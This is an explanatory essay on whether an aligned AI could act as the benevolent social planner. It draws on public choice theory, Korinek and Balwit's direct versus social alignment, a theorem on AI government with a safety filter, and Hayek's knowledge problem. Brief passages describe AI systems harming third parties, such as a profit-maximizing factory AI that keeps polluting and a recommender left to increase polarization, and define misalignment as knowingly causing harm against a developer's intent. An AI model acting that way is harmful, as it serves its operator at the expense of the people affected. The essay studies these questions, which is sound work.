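# Would an aligned AI make the benevolent social planner real?

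## What is the benevolent social planner, and why does AI reopen the question?

The benevolent social planner is an imaginary decision-maker in welfare economics, the branch of economics that asks which arrangements leave people better or worse off. The planner chooses an allocation for a whole society (who produces what, and who gets what) to make social welfare as high as circumstances allow. Economists use the planner to work out what the best outcome would be, then compare markets and policies with that outcome. Since the 1890s, critics have objected that this exercise assumes a government unlike any real one. Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens the dispute because designers can, at least in principle, choose a machine's goals.

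### The planner's problem

In its general form, the problem is to choose an allocation x that maximizes

W(u1(x), u2(x), ..., un(x))

within certain constraints. Each u stands for the welfare level of one person under that allocation. W is the social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare levels of all individuals into one ranking or score. The constraints are of two kinds. Resource constraints stop the planner from handing out more than exists or than people can produce. Information constraints limit it to acting on what it can observe, or on what people have some reason to tell it truthfully.

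A small case shows how this works. Suppose the planner has 100 loaves of bread to divide between Ann and Ben. Both gain from bread, though each further loaf adds less than the one before. Let Ann's welfare be the square root of the number of loaves she gets, and Ben's twice the square root of his, so that Ben gets twice as much out of any given amount. The best division then depends on the form of W:

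| What W measures | Ann's loaves | Ben's loaves | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two welfare levels | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Their product | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| The lower of the two | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The bread and the people are the same in every row. A planner who adds up welfare sends most of the loaves to Ben, because each loaf does him more good. A planner who looks only at the worse-off person sends most of them to Ann, because she gets less from each loaf and would otherwise be worse off. Each of these planners is benevolent in the ordinary sense, since none wants any bread for itself, so benevolence alone does not determine W. It is also not obvious that W can come from the people themselves. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meeting a short list of reasonable-looking conditions can combine individual rankings into a social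 ranking.

Now suppose the planner cannot see how much each person benefits from bread and has to ask. Under the adding rule, whoever claims to be like Ben gets more, so both will claim it. The planner therefore learns nothing from their answers and can do no better than giving them 50 loaves each. Total welfare is then 21.2, against 22.4 for the division a fully informed planner would choose, which economists call the first best.

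Randall Holcombe, an economist at Florida State University, describes how economists use the planner, a practice he criticizes. The analyst builds a model, finds its optimal result, identifies what keeps the economy from reaching it, and recommends a policy that removes the obstacle. The optimum might be an efficient use of resources, a growth path, a distribution of income, or full employment with low inflation.

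Suppose a factory earns a daily profit of 12q − q² dollars from producing q tonnes, while its waste costs the people downstream $4 per tonne. The owner produces 6 tonnes and earns $36, and the neighbours lose $24. A planner who counts a dollar the same whoever holds it would choose 4 tonnes, where profit is $32 and the damage is $16, which raises the total net gain from $12 to $16. A tax of $4 per tonne would make 4 tonnes the owner's most profitable choice. But the analysis gives no reason for a government to set the tax at $4. It might prefer no tax, to please the owner, or a tax of $6, which raises the most revenue.

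### The public choice objection

Public choice is the study of politics that treats voters, politicians and officials as people with their own interests and limited knowledge. Its founders took their complaint about the planner from Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist who published a book on public finance in 1896. The best-known wording comes from James Buchanan, the American economist who received the Nobel prize in 1986. In a 1977 paper quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Buchanan credited Wicksell with the observation that "most economists talk as if they are advising a benevolent despot". Buchanan added that no such despot exists and that governments embody "the choices and the actions of quite ordinary people", including the bureaucrats who carry out policy decisions, some of them their own.

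In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), the English translation of an essay in his 1896 book, Wicksell denied that executives and legislatures are "pure organs of the community". He wrote that members of parliament, with few exceptions, are "precisely as interested in the general welfare as are their constituents". A primer on Econlib reproduces the passage. Even this fairly mild claim, that politicians are no better than the people who elect them, contradicts the assumption that they want only the general good.

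Wicksell proposed a voting rule in place of a good ruler. Parliament should vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agrees. Suppose a bridge costs 90 and is worth 60 to one group and 40 to another. Some division of the cost, say 54 and 36, leaves both groups better off, so both can vote for it. If the bridge were worth only 80 in total, no division would win both groups' votes. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) quotes his conclusion that failure to find an acceptable division is the only possible proof that a project is not worth its cost. The vote tests whether a project is worthwhile, so nobody has to calculate a social optimum. Wicksell expected the state to take on more tasks under this rule, because people would no longer fear paying for things they did not want. By Thomas's account, he also thought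 the rule could be abused, for example by an executive with private motives or a minority that uses its veto to obstruct.

Buchanan came across this work as a young economist in Chicago and began translating it at once, as he recalled in *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (1986). The Dallas Fed's *James M. Buchanan* (2003) quotes him naming Wicksell's warning as one of three reasons he had always been an outsider in the profession. He and the Australian economist Geoffrey Brennan later turned the warning into a rule of method. Their *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985) argued that an analyst should use the same model of human behaviour in markets and in politics. If a study assumes greedy managers and selfless officials and finds that a public agency serves people better than private firms, its result may come entirely from that assumption rather than from any difference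 between the institutions. Officials may behave better than managers, but then the analyst should look for the rule or incentive that makes them do so. Anyone who assumes that human nature is different in government carries the burden of proof.

The rule of symmetry does not by itself imply that people are selfish, as its proponents acknowledged. In a passage of his Nobel lecture reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2017), Buchanan said the theory needs to assume only that people put some positive value on their own economic interest. Brennan and Buchanan still preferred to design institutions around a self-interested official, and they used the example of building a house to explain why. A client hires a builder she believes is honest, but she and her lawyer draw up the contract as if he were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect her in that case. They recognized that this approach has a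 drawback, since a constitutional ban on budget deficits restricts a far-sighted finance minister as well as a reckless one.

The two economists conceded that the weight the precaution deserves depends on how far self-interest moves the people in office. Their case against the benevolent despot therefore rests partly on evidence about what motivates officials. If someone could build a decision-maker, such as an AI, with different motives, and could show that it had them, the rule of symmetry would give no reason to treat it like a politician.

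Buchanan also had an objection that would hold even then. He thought there was no public good to discover, only the separate valuations of separate people, and that politics was the process of reaching terms among them. *The Myth of Benevolence* (Brennan and Buchanan 1985) says that believers in the benevolent despot instead picture politics as something like a jury trial. The defendant either did it or did not, whatever the jurors feel, and they think the public good is likewise a fact "out there" for the wisest to find. (Brennan had doubts about tying the argument so closely to the denial of objective values, and a footnote records the disagreement.) Buchanan's earlier book, *Public Finance in Democratic Process*, makes the point by comparison with doctors. Patients willingly hand decisions to a physician because both sides know what good health is and can more or less measure it. Citizens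 share no such standard for public decisions, except perhaps in wartime, and a more capable or more honest expert would not supply one, so they have far less reason to hand those decisions over.

### What changes when the planner is a machine

Public choice theory is about people, who have the same motives in a ministry as in a business. An AI system has no career, no family to support and no election to win, so it need not share those motives, although its training could give it goals that work in a similar way. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes this difference in terms of principals and agents, where an agent acts on behalf of a person or body called the principal. The standard economic theory takes the agent's goals as given. An employer cannot remove a worker's dislike of hard work, so the employer offers a bonus to offset it. The developer of an AI system instead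 tries to give it the right goal in the first place.

Korinek and Balwit point out that the contrast is less sharp than it looks, since parents and military leaders also try to instil goals, and programmers have to work around the limits of their tools. Installing a goal can also go wrong at three steps. The principal may misjudge what she wants, she may fail to convey it to the system, or the system may translate the goal into the wrong actions. But if all three steps succeed, the agent has no separate interest for an incentive scheme to restrain, which economists have never been able to say of a civil servant.

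Success in this sense does not determine whose goals the machine has, so Korinek and Balwit separate two meanings of "aligned". A directly aligned AI system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals that take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In the example of the factory on the river, the owner might put an AI system in charge and tell it to maximize profit. If the system is directly aligned, it will choose 6 tonnes a day, probably finding that level faster than a human manager could, and the neighbours will still lose 24. A socially aligned system would choose 4 tonnes. Further work on making the directly aligned system follow its instructions would not help the neighbours, because it is already following them.

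Korinek and Balwit's examples illustrate the same distinction. A developer who wants unbiased hiring leaves race out of the training data, but the software infers it from names and addresses. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the developer did not get what he wanted. Another developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarization, and changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what its developer wants at society's expense.

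Putting a government in the owner's place does not close the gap. Brennan's 1998 foreword to Brennan and Buchanan's *The Power to Tax* separates two assumptions behind the benevolent despot: that politics does not constrain the ruler, and that the ruler wants only to do good. The book keeps the first assumption and drops the second, which leaves a state that raises as much revenue as it can. An AI system directly aligned with such a state's tax office would increase the despot's power by making tax collection more effective, but it would not change the despot's motives.

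Social alignment comes much closer to the planner. Korinek and Balwit take their benchmark, ideal social alignment, from welfare economics and offer social welfare functions as formal versions of it. They consider the ideal unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. In the bread example, all three versions of W agree that 50 loaves each is better than 40 each with 20 left to rot. They disagree about how 20 and 80 compares with 80 and 20, so a system that followed only the rankings they share would have no instruction for choosing between those two. In the factory example, the owner loses 4 in profit if the machine stops at 4 tonnes, so he has no reason of his own to buy a socially aligned one. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment will generally need outside pressure, through social norms, markets, the design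 of the technology, or laws written by the legislators Wicksell was talking about.

Two answers to the old dispute are now possible. The first is that alignment supplies the missing benevolence. Public choice theorists rejected the planner largely because they thought nobody in government has the required motives. This answer accepts everything they said about human officials, but holds that the objection about motives no longer applies if engineers can give a machine the general welfare as its goal. The remaining questions are whether the machine would know enough and whether it could get its plans carried out.

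The rival answer is that alignment moves the problem to whoever sets the goals. A machine has to maximize some particular W, and a person or group has to choose it. They may be several steps removed from the citizens they claim to act for. They also have careers and constituencies, and the rule of symmetry applies to them in full. Their choice can matter a great deal even when everyone involved means well. Between the first row of the table and the last, 60 of the 100 loaves change hands, so Ann and Ben would each want a vote on which row the machine follows.

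## Which of the planner's assumptions would alignment satisfy?

If alignment succeeded completely, an AI system's only goal would be the general welfare, and it would match the imaginary planner in benevolence. But the planner is also omniscient, meaning that it knows people's preferences and abilities, the available resources and the effects of its actions. It also has the capacity to compute the best plan and have it carried out. A government with any two of these traits can still fail because it lacks the third.

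### Two out of three

A ruler may lack only the planner's benevolence. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) compared roving bandits, who steal whatever they find, with a "stationary bandit", who settles in one place and takes his share as taxes. People produce more when they expect to keep part of it, so a secure autocrat provides peace and other public goods to raise his own revenue. His subjects might mistake this for kindness until he expects to lose power soon. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 15 a year in tax. A ruler who expects 20 more years in power would collect 300 in tax, so he leaves the mill alone. If he expects only three more years, he would collect 45, so he seizes it. His knowledge and military power are the same in both cases.

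China's campaign against sparrows shows what can happen when a government has the power to act but misjudges the effects. In 1958 the state included sparrows in its Four Pests Campaign, which *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as an effort to improve agriculture. But sparrows also kept other pests down. The paper compares places by how well they suited sparrows and finds that harvests fell further where more of the birds would have lived. The state's food procurement made the losses worse, and the paper's estimates imply nearly two million excess deaths. Whatever else the leaders wanted, they had no reason to want smaller harvests. The case is not purely one of misjudgment, though, because scientists had warned of the danger. A planner who cared only about the harvest would have had every reason to listen, so better motives might have led to better knowledge.

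An Indian scheme to get nurses to come to work had a sensible aim and good information, but the government could not make it last. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2016) report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* that a non-governmental organization recorded which nurses were present at public health facilities, and the government took steps to punish the worst absentees. This worked extremely well at first. After a few months, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and eighteen months after the start the scheme had no effect. An AI system with the same aim and attendance records would have faced the same local administration.

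### Relaxing motive and knowledge separately

Economists who study robust political economy ask how well institutions work when the people in them are selfish or ignorant. *Introduction* (Cowen 2016), which opens a journal symposium on the approach, traces the idea to a comparison by David Levy. Robust statistical methods give up some precision to limit the damage from bad data. Levy suggested that robust institutions similarly limit the harm from badly motivated officials by giving up some of the good that well-meaning ones could do. Peter Boettke, Peter Leeson and J. Robert Subrick then extended the idea to cover limited knowledge as well as bad motives.

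*Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy* (Boettke and Leeson 2004) distinguishes an easy case from a hard case. An economist can defend a system under the conditions that suit it best, which is the easy case, or assume bad conditions and ask whether the system still works, which is the hard case. Adam Smith addressed the hard case for motives when he argued that selfish butchers and bakers would still feed their customers. Friedrich Hayek addressed it for knowledge when he argued that prices let people coordinate even though each knows very little.

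The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought socialist planning would fail even under assumptions that favored it. As Boettke and Leeson recount, he granted his opponents that the planners were able, wise and well-intentioned, that everyone agreed on the final goals, and that people would work as hard as they do under competition. He also granted that the planners had all the technical knowledge of the age and a complete inventory of materials and workers. He argued that if the state owns every machine and field, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices, and without prices the planners cannot tell which use of a machine is most valuable.

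Mises had already granted the planners everything that alignment would give them, so alignment does not answer his argument. But he was arguing against a state that owns all the means of production. If firms still bought and sold machines, an AI system that set the tax on the factory's waste could use the prices his planners lacked. His argument therefore applies much more to some jobs that people might give an AI planner than to others.

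Boettke and Leeson write that under complete benevolence and omniscience "any political economic organization is workable". Capacity seems to pose no separate problem in that case only because the benevolence they have in mind extends to everyone. If the nurses and their supervisors had wanted what the government wanted, nobody would have invented exempt days. An aligned AI planner would be one benevolent agent among many ordinary people, so its capacity would depend partly on their motives.

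The theory of implementation, a branch of economics about designing rules for people who have private information, separates motive from knowledge just as critics of planning do. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes a planner with a rule that picks the desirable outcomes for every possible state of the world, including people's preferences. The planner does not observe which state is the real one, so it needs a procedure for getting this information from people, just as the earlier planner had to ask Ann and Ben about bread.

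But motive and knowledge affect each other. Cowen reports the political economist Mark Pennington's suggestion that the framers of a constitution also face a knowledge problem, since they have to know which restraints on selfish officials will work. Cowen also concedes that the evidence does not show that politicians are as self-interested as people in markets. Robust political economy requires only the weaker claim that self-interest in office is a danger worth guarding against.

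### How much benevolence is enough?

Training might make an AI system mostly but not entirely benevolent. In *How much benevolence is benevolent enough?*, Leeson (2006) concluded that partial benevolence may achieve nothing in a democracy.

His model has two politicians with equal control over policy. Each can make good policy or cater to special interests, for example by granting an industry a tariff. With numbers in place of Leeson's letters, one politician's private payoffs might look like this:

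| His choice | The other makes good policy | The other caters |
|---|---|---|
| Make good policy | 8 | 0 |
| Cater to special interests | 10 | 5 |

The public does best when both politicians make good policy, much worse when one caters, and worst when both do. A selfish politician caters whatever the other does, because catering yields 10 rather than 8 if the other makes good policy, and 5 rather than 0 if the other caters. So both cater and get 5 each, although each could have had 8 if both had made good policy.

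A partly benevolent politician, in Leeson's sense, cares enough about the public to prefer most that he and his colleague both make good policy. But he refuses to be the only one who gives up the spoils, so if his colleague is going to cater, he would rather cater too, even though the public is then worse off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each go after a hare if they doubt the other. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both politicians make good policy and one in which both cater.

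Whether both politicians make good policy or both cater depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose concern for the public raises the value of joint good policy from 8 to 12 for each politician, and the other payoffs stay the same. If a politician thinks his colleague will make good policy with probability ρ, then good policy is worth 12ρ to him and catering is worth 10ρ + 5(1 − ρ). Good policy is worth more only if ρ is above 5/7, or about 71%. In general, the threshold is (b/2)/(a − b/2), where a is the value he puts on joint good policy and b is the value of being the only one who caters.

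Leeson thinks politicians have little reason for that much trust. A single ballot hardly ever matters, so most voters do not follow how their representatives vote, and a politician cannot rely on them to punish a colleague who breaks an agreement. Rivals for office have more reason to expose favours to special interests, but they often cannot tell a favour from an honest policy. The two politicians might agree to take turns at catering, in which case each would get 10 and 0 in alternate rounds. That averages 5, the same as if both cater every time, so the threat to go back to mutual catering deters nobody. Leeson concludes that benevolence in politics is "all-or-nothing", and that the usual assumption of selfish politicians gives good predictions even if it is an inaccurate description of them.

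That conclusion is stronger than the model supports. If a politician valued joint good policy at 55 instead of 12, the threshold would fall to 10%, and a fairly suspicious person could meet it. More concern for the public therefore makes the good outcome easier to reach, even when benevolence is far from total. The result also depends on Leeson's definition of partial benevolence, under which a politician will let the public suffer to avoid being the loser.

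A single AI planner in full control of policy avoids the trap because it has no colleagues to distrust. If it ranks good policy first, it can choose that policy. Its benevolence does not have to be complete, but it has to outweigh any other goals left by training, or the planner would cater to those instead.

If the AI system shares control with human politicians, trust matters again. Suppose the system is fully benevolent and makes good policy whatever its colleague does. A partly benevolent politician who is sure of this gets 12 from good policy and 10 from catering, so he makes good policy too. If he doubts the system, he may cater anyway, so people's ability to verify its alignment also matters. A selfish politician caters for the 10, and the public ends up only slightly better off than if both had catered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues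 at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls harms of this general kind structural risks, defined as harms that arise among several people, organizations or AI systems and that changing one system's alignment would not have prevented.

### A theorem about an AI government

Leeson's politicians know which policy is good. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, drop that assumption and ask how much an AI system would have to know. They describe a government's job, in theory, as predicting how each course of action would change society and selecting the course with the highest social welfare.

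Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an agent as aligned exactly when each of its actions maximizes the expected total of future social welfare, discounted over time. This definition covers motive, prediction and calculation together, so it is far more demanding than the common technical usage, in which an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want (*Misalignment or misuse?*, 2025). An AI system that sincerely wanted larger harvests and had the sparrows killed would have the right motive, but it would not be aligned by their definition, because its action did not maximize welfare.

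To make it precise, they use a social Markov decision process, a model in which society moves from state to state and the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A state describes every person and their surroundings. The agent chooses from a finite list of actions, such as possible tax rates. Each person has a utility for each state, and the social welfare function W combines these as before. (The authors allow a family of such functions, from the average to ones that give the worse-off more weight.) The agent's score is the expected value of

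W(s1) + γW(s2) + γ²W(s3) + ...

where s1, s2 and so on are the states that follow its actions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later welfare count for less.

The agent does not know the true probabilities of moving between states. It has a world model, which estimates them. For each available action it uses the model to simulate possible futures, asks a sample of citizens to rate the states that come up, and then takes the action with the best estimated total. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a policy of this kind can come within any chosen distance ε of the best possible score, provided that the world model is accurate enough. A sufficient condition is

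D < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / 8R²

Here R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. It measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match. The condition must hold for every state and every action.

Let W be the average of people's utilities, let utilities run from 0 to 1, and let γ be 0.95. R is then 20, because a society that was perfectly satisfied for ever would score 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 20. If the tolerated loss ε is 1, the right-hand side is 0.05⁴ / (8 × 400), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The model's probability for any event can then be off by no more than about 0.00003. A model that put the chance of a recession at 50.01% when the true chance was 50% would fail the condition.

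The bound is so tight partly because errors build up. A small mistake about the next step feeds into the estimate of every later one, and the agent then repeatedly chooses actions on the strength of these estimates. If its estimates of total welfare are off by up to some amount, the loss from acting on them can be as much as 2/(1 − γ) times that amount, which is 40 times in this example. The more a planner cares about the distant future, the worse this gets. The table keeps the tolerated loss at 5% of the range:

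| Discount factor | Weight on welfare 20 steps ahead | Range of scores | Largest divergence allowed | Largest error in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 |

A planner with a cruder model might still govern very well, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof has to cover the worst case, in which errors may occur in any state, including states that society would never enter, and always push the choice the wrong way. Real errors can be harmless. For example, a planner whose model overestimates welfare by the same amount under every tax rate will still choose the right rate.

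The theorem also does little to show whether anyone could run the calculation. In the example above, even with a perfect world model and only two actions to choose from, an agent using the proof's settings would have to look 158 steps ahead and simulate so many futures that the number has more than two thousand digits. A cleverer method might need far fewer. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call their policy "computable" because the work does not grow with the number of possible states, and they say they were not yet looking for an efficient policy. They expect better algorithms to reduce the computation but not to make the model more accurate, and they think it unlikely that such a policy could be a primary tool for social decisions.

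They therefore propose a weaker standard, which they call a safe policy. Without having to find the best action, a safe policy must avoid, with high probability, any action expected to leave society unable to reach a chosen level of welfare, even with the best later decisions. Selling all the seed grain to pay for a festival might please everyone this year and still fail this test. The method can filter the actions of any other system, such as one built on a large language model. It estimates the welfare society could still reach after each action, subtracts a safety margin for errors in the estimate, and blocks actions that fall below the chosen level.

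The filter can work with a much less accurate model than the first theorem requires. In the same example, if the minimum is 10 out of 20 and simulation uses no resources, some actions could pass as long as the possible error in any probability stayed below about 0.012, several hundred times the error the theorem allows. As the model gets less accurate, the margin grows until the filter blocks every action. The system then stops operating, and someone else would have to govern.

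Berdoz and Wattenhofer list further limits. They assume that people's preferences never change, and that citizens can observe and judge an entire state of society when they report their utilities. Adding up these reports requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which they leave to philosophy. Measuring a world model's accuracy exactly requires already knowing the true probabilities, so a real government would have to rely on a cautious estimate.

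Capacity also enters their model implicitly, through the probabilities of what follows an action, including what officials do with their orders. To evaluate the Indian attendance scheme, the world model would have to predict that the local administration would hand out exempt days. A planner that foresaw this could avoid wasting money on the scheme, but it would still have no way to get the nurses to come to work.

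### What a proof of good motives would leave open

AI developers already separate motive from knowledge when they classify failures. Shah and colleagues call a failure misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system does not know that harm will follow. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. Better goals would not have given the agent that knowledge. For mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on actions and gradual deployment, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. A social planner could likewise try a policy in one district first. A local trial would have been a good way to discover the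 effects of killing sparrows, but trials are less help with policies that take decades to show their effects or that work only if the whole country adopts them.

An AI's capacity to carry out the plan also needs separate evidence. Public bodies must follow legal and procedural rules, so an AI agent that reaches the right decision by illegal means has not carried out the plan. Officials often rely on benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do, to judge whether an agent is fit for such work. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that these tests do not adequately reflect what public institutions require.

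Alignment in the ordinary sense bears directly on only one of the planner's three assumptions, that the planner aims at the general welfare. It may help with the others, since a system that aims for the right outcome has reason to look for missing information and to admit what it does not know. But even conclusive proof that an AI system's only goal was the general welfare would not show that it could predict a harvest, or that a district health office would do what it asked.

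## Could an AI know what a planner needs to know?

Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that no planner could know enough. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) was a reply to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, two economists who held that a well-informed planning board could run a whole economy efficiently. Hayek granted that anyone who had all the relevant information, a settled set of preferences and a full list of the available means could work out the best plan by logic alone. But he argued that nobody ever has all that information, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's minds.

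### Hayek's argument

A panel of experts might hold most of a society's scientific knowledge, but Hayek was more interested in what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman may know that a machine stands idle in the afternoons. Hayek thought such facts were as useful to society as better techniques, but they go out of date quickly, and statistics cannot convey them to a central authority. To produce a total, a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

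A planner can't draw up one plan and keep to it, because suppliers fail to deliver and machines break down. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot. They also need some information about the rest of the economy, which prices summarize for them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although hardly any of them know about the mine and nobody has ordered them to.

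Hayek also criticized economists' habit of supposing that one mind has all the facts. He wrote that this is "to assume the problem away". The division of bread between Ann and Ben was easy to calculate only because the example stated how much each gained from a loaf.

### Too much to process, or not there to collect?

On one reading, Hayek's objection is computational. The facts exist, but there are too many for anyone to gather and process in time. Lange read him roughly this way and later looked to computers for the answer. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes Lange calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He thought an electronic computer could solve the same equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for the Soviet economy, but the authorities balked at the cost.

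Economists later worked out how much information the task requires. *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Truth on the Market, 2023) recounts that Mount and Reiter showed in 1974 that no method of reaching efficient outcomes can use less information than competitive markets do, and that Jordan showed in 1982 that no other method can match them. They measured information by how many numbers people have to communicate. For a million people trading a thousand goods, the minimum is just under a billion, which would fit on a memory stick. Markets save information, but the saving matters less as computing gets cheaper. Getting the numbers is harder, because people have to work out what they would trade and report it honestly.

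The stronger reading is that some of the information cannot be collected. Some of it is tacit, which means people use it but can't put it into words, as when they ride a bicycle. Other information does not exist until people make choices. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, compares markets with sporting events, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner in advance. People discover through competition which things count as goods, which are scarce, and how valuable they are. A faster computer would not help a planner with facts that nobody has yet discovered.

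Hayek conceded in the same lecture that a fully informed mind could choose any feasible combination of goods and distribute it as it saw fit. He also accepted that people could produce more than markets do if a computer held everything that anyone knew or could learn. But he claimed that nobody knew how to get all that information into the computer. New technology could in principle provide a way, and Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that central planning is impossible in principle.

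### What happens when local knowledge can move

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI would affect Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. It uses the property rights theory of the firm, a theory of who should own a business's assets when contracts cannot cover everything that might happen. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce output and divide the proceeds.

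The parties divide what they produce together using the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties might join the group. A manager's effort pays off in up to three ways, each with its own weight in the formula. It makes the whole chain more productive (1/3), makes her partnership with headquarters more productive (1/6) and, if she owns her café, raises what she could earn alone if negotiations failed (1/2).

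Whether she should own the café depends largely on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ measures how much more her effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value she could get without headquarters. Suppose an hour of extra effort adds $60 to what one café and headquarters can earn together, and α is 0.2, so she could get $12 alone. Her share of the gain from the whole chain is the same whoever owns the café. Beyond that share, she receives 60/6 + 12/2 = $16 if she owns it. If headquarters owns both cafés and λ is 2, the hour adds $120 to the partnership and she receives 120/6 = $20, though she could earn nothing alone. She has more reason to work under central ownership whenever λ is above 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 here. Since headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, central ownership then produces more in total.

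To represent Hayek's view, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. Even if headquarters owns both buildings, it gets nothing from a café whose manager it isn't working with. Its ownership therefore loses the advantage of coordinating the pair but still takes away each manager's fallback, so the managers should own the cafés.

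AI changes this result in two ways. The first is codification, which turns what people know into data that a company can copy and send. AI systems can read old records, learn from recordings of skilled workers, and find patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now work it out from sales data. Once headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again. Central control is then certain to produce more if coordination matters enough, but codification alone does not guarantee this.

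The second channel is the capacity to process information. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, it gains from coordinating only those K. Central ownership is then sure to do better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters could handle ten cafés. A multiplier of 2.4 would be enough if AI let it handle 50, and 1.2 if it could handle all 100.

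Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less discretion, and they find early signs of all three. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Other studies found that companies investing more in information technology grow larger.

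Most of this happened before the AI systems the model describes, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also list forces that favour local decisions: rare situations with little data, decisions that cannot wait for a message to travel, and laws that require a human in charge. Market concentration can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to information, such as lax merger enforcement.

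A bigger difficulty in extending the model from firms to whole economies is that Walmart plans using market prices. Its managers know what a truck costs because other companies also buy trucks. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, takes up the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that a firm can calculate its profits only if outside markets exist for the things it uses. A company that owned everything would have no such markets, as Mises said of the socialist state. Davidson adds the case of General Motors, which collected local information for its central managers but discovered in a 1924 downturn that it had no reliable figures on its own car sales, and hired an outside firm to supply data on new registrations. That case is less persuasive, since a modern company could get the same figures from its dealers' computers within seconds.

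In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published response to the paper, University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb objects that tacit knowledge is often held at headquarters. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out much of the local work. AI might therefore teach the café manager what headquarters knows, and she could leave to run her own business. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. His prediction depends on many people having access to powerful AI, which he expects if it spreads as computers and the internet did.

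Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also move outward, but they expect central control to prevail where local units depend heavily on one another. Their model cannot settle the question, because it takes λ and α as given and they do not estimate either. The model also assumes that local knowledge already exists, but a manager who has lost her fallback has less reason to keep learning about the neighbourhood, so headquarters' record of local tastes might become outdated.

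### Knowledge that people create by choosing

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued that "AI socialism" answers only a superficial version of Hayek's argument. His first reason was political. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine's grain in the early 1930s, and he used it to take as much as he could while five million people starved. A planner who cared only about the general welfare would not do this, so the famine is a reason to doubt that a real planner would be benevolent. Acemoglu's second reason applies even to a benevolent planner. Hayek was concerned with how people adapt to change, which involves creating information as well as processing it.

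Davidson illustrates this with an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone asked you what you would pay for a can of sparkling water, you probably could not say. You find out when you are at an airport with a free fountain nearby and cans at $1.99. The answer may be different after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Davidson concludes that an AI system can have information about such choices but not the knowledge that people form while making them.

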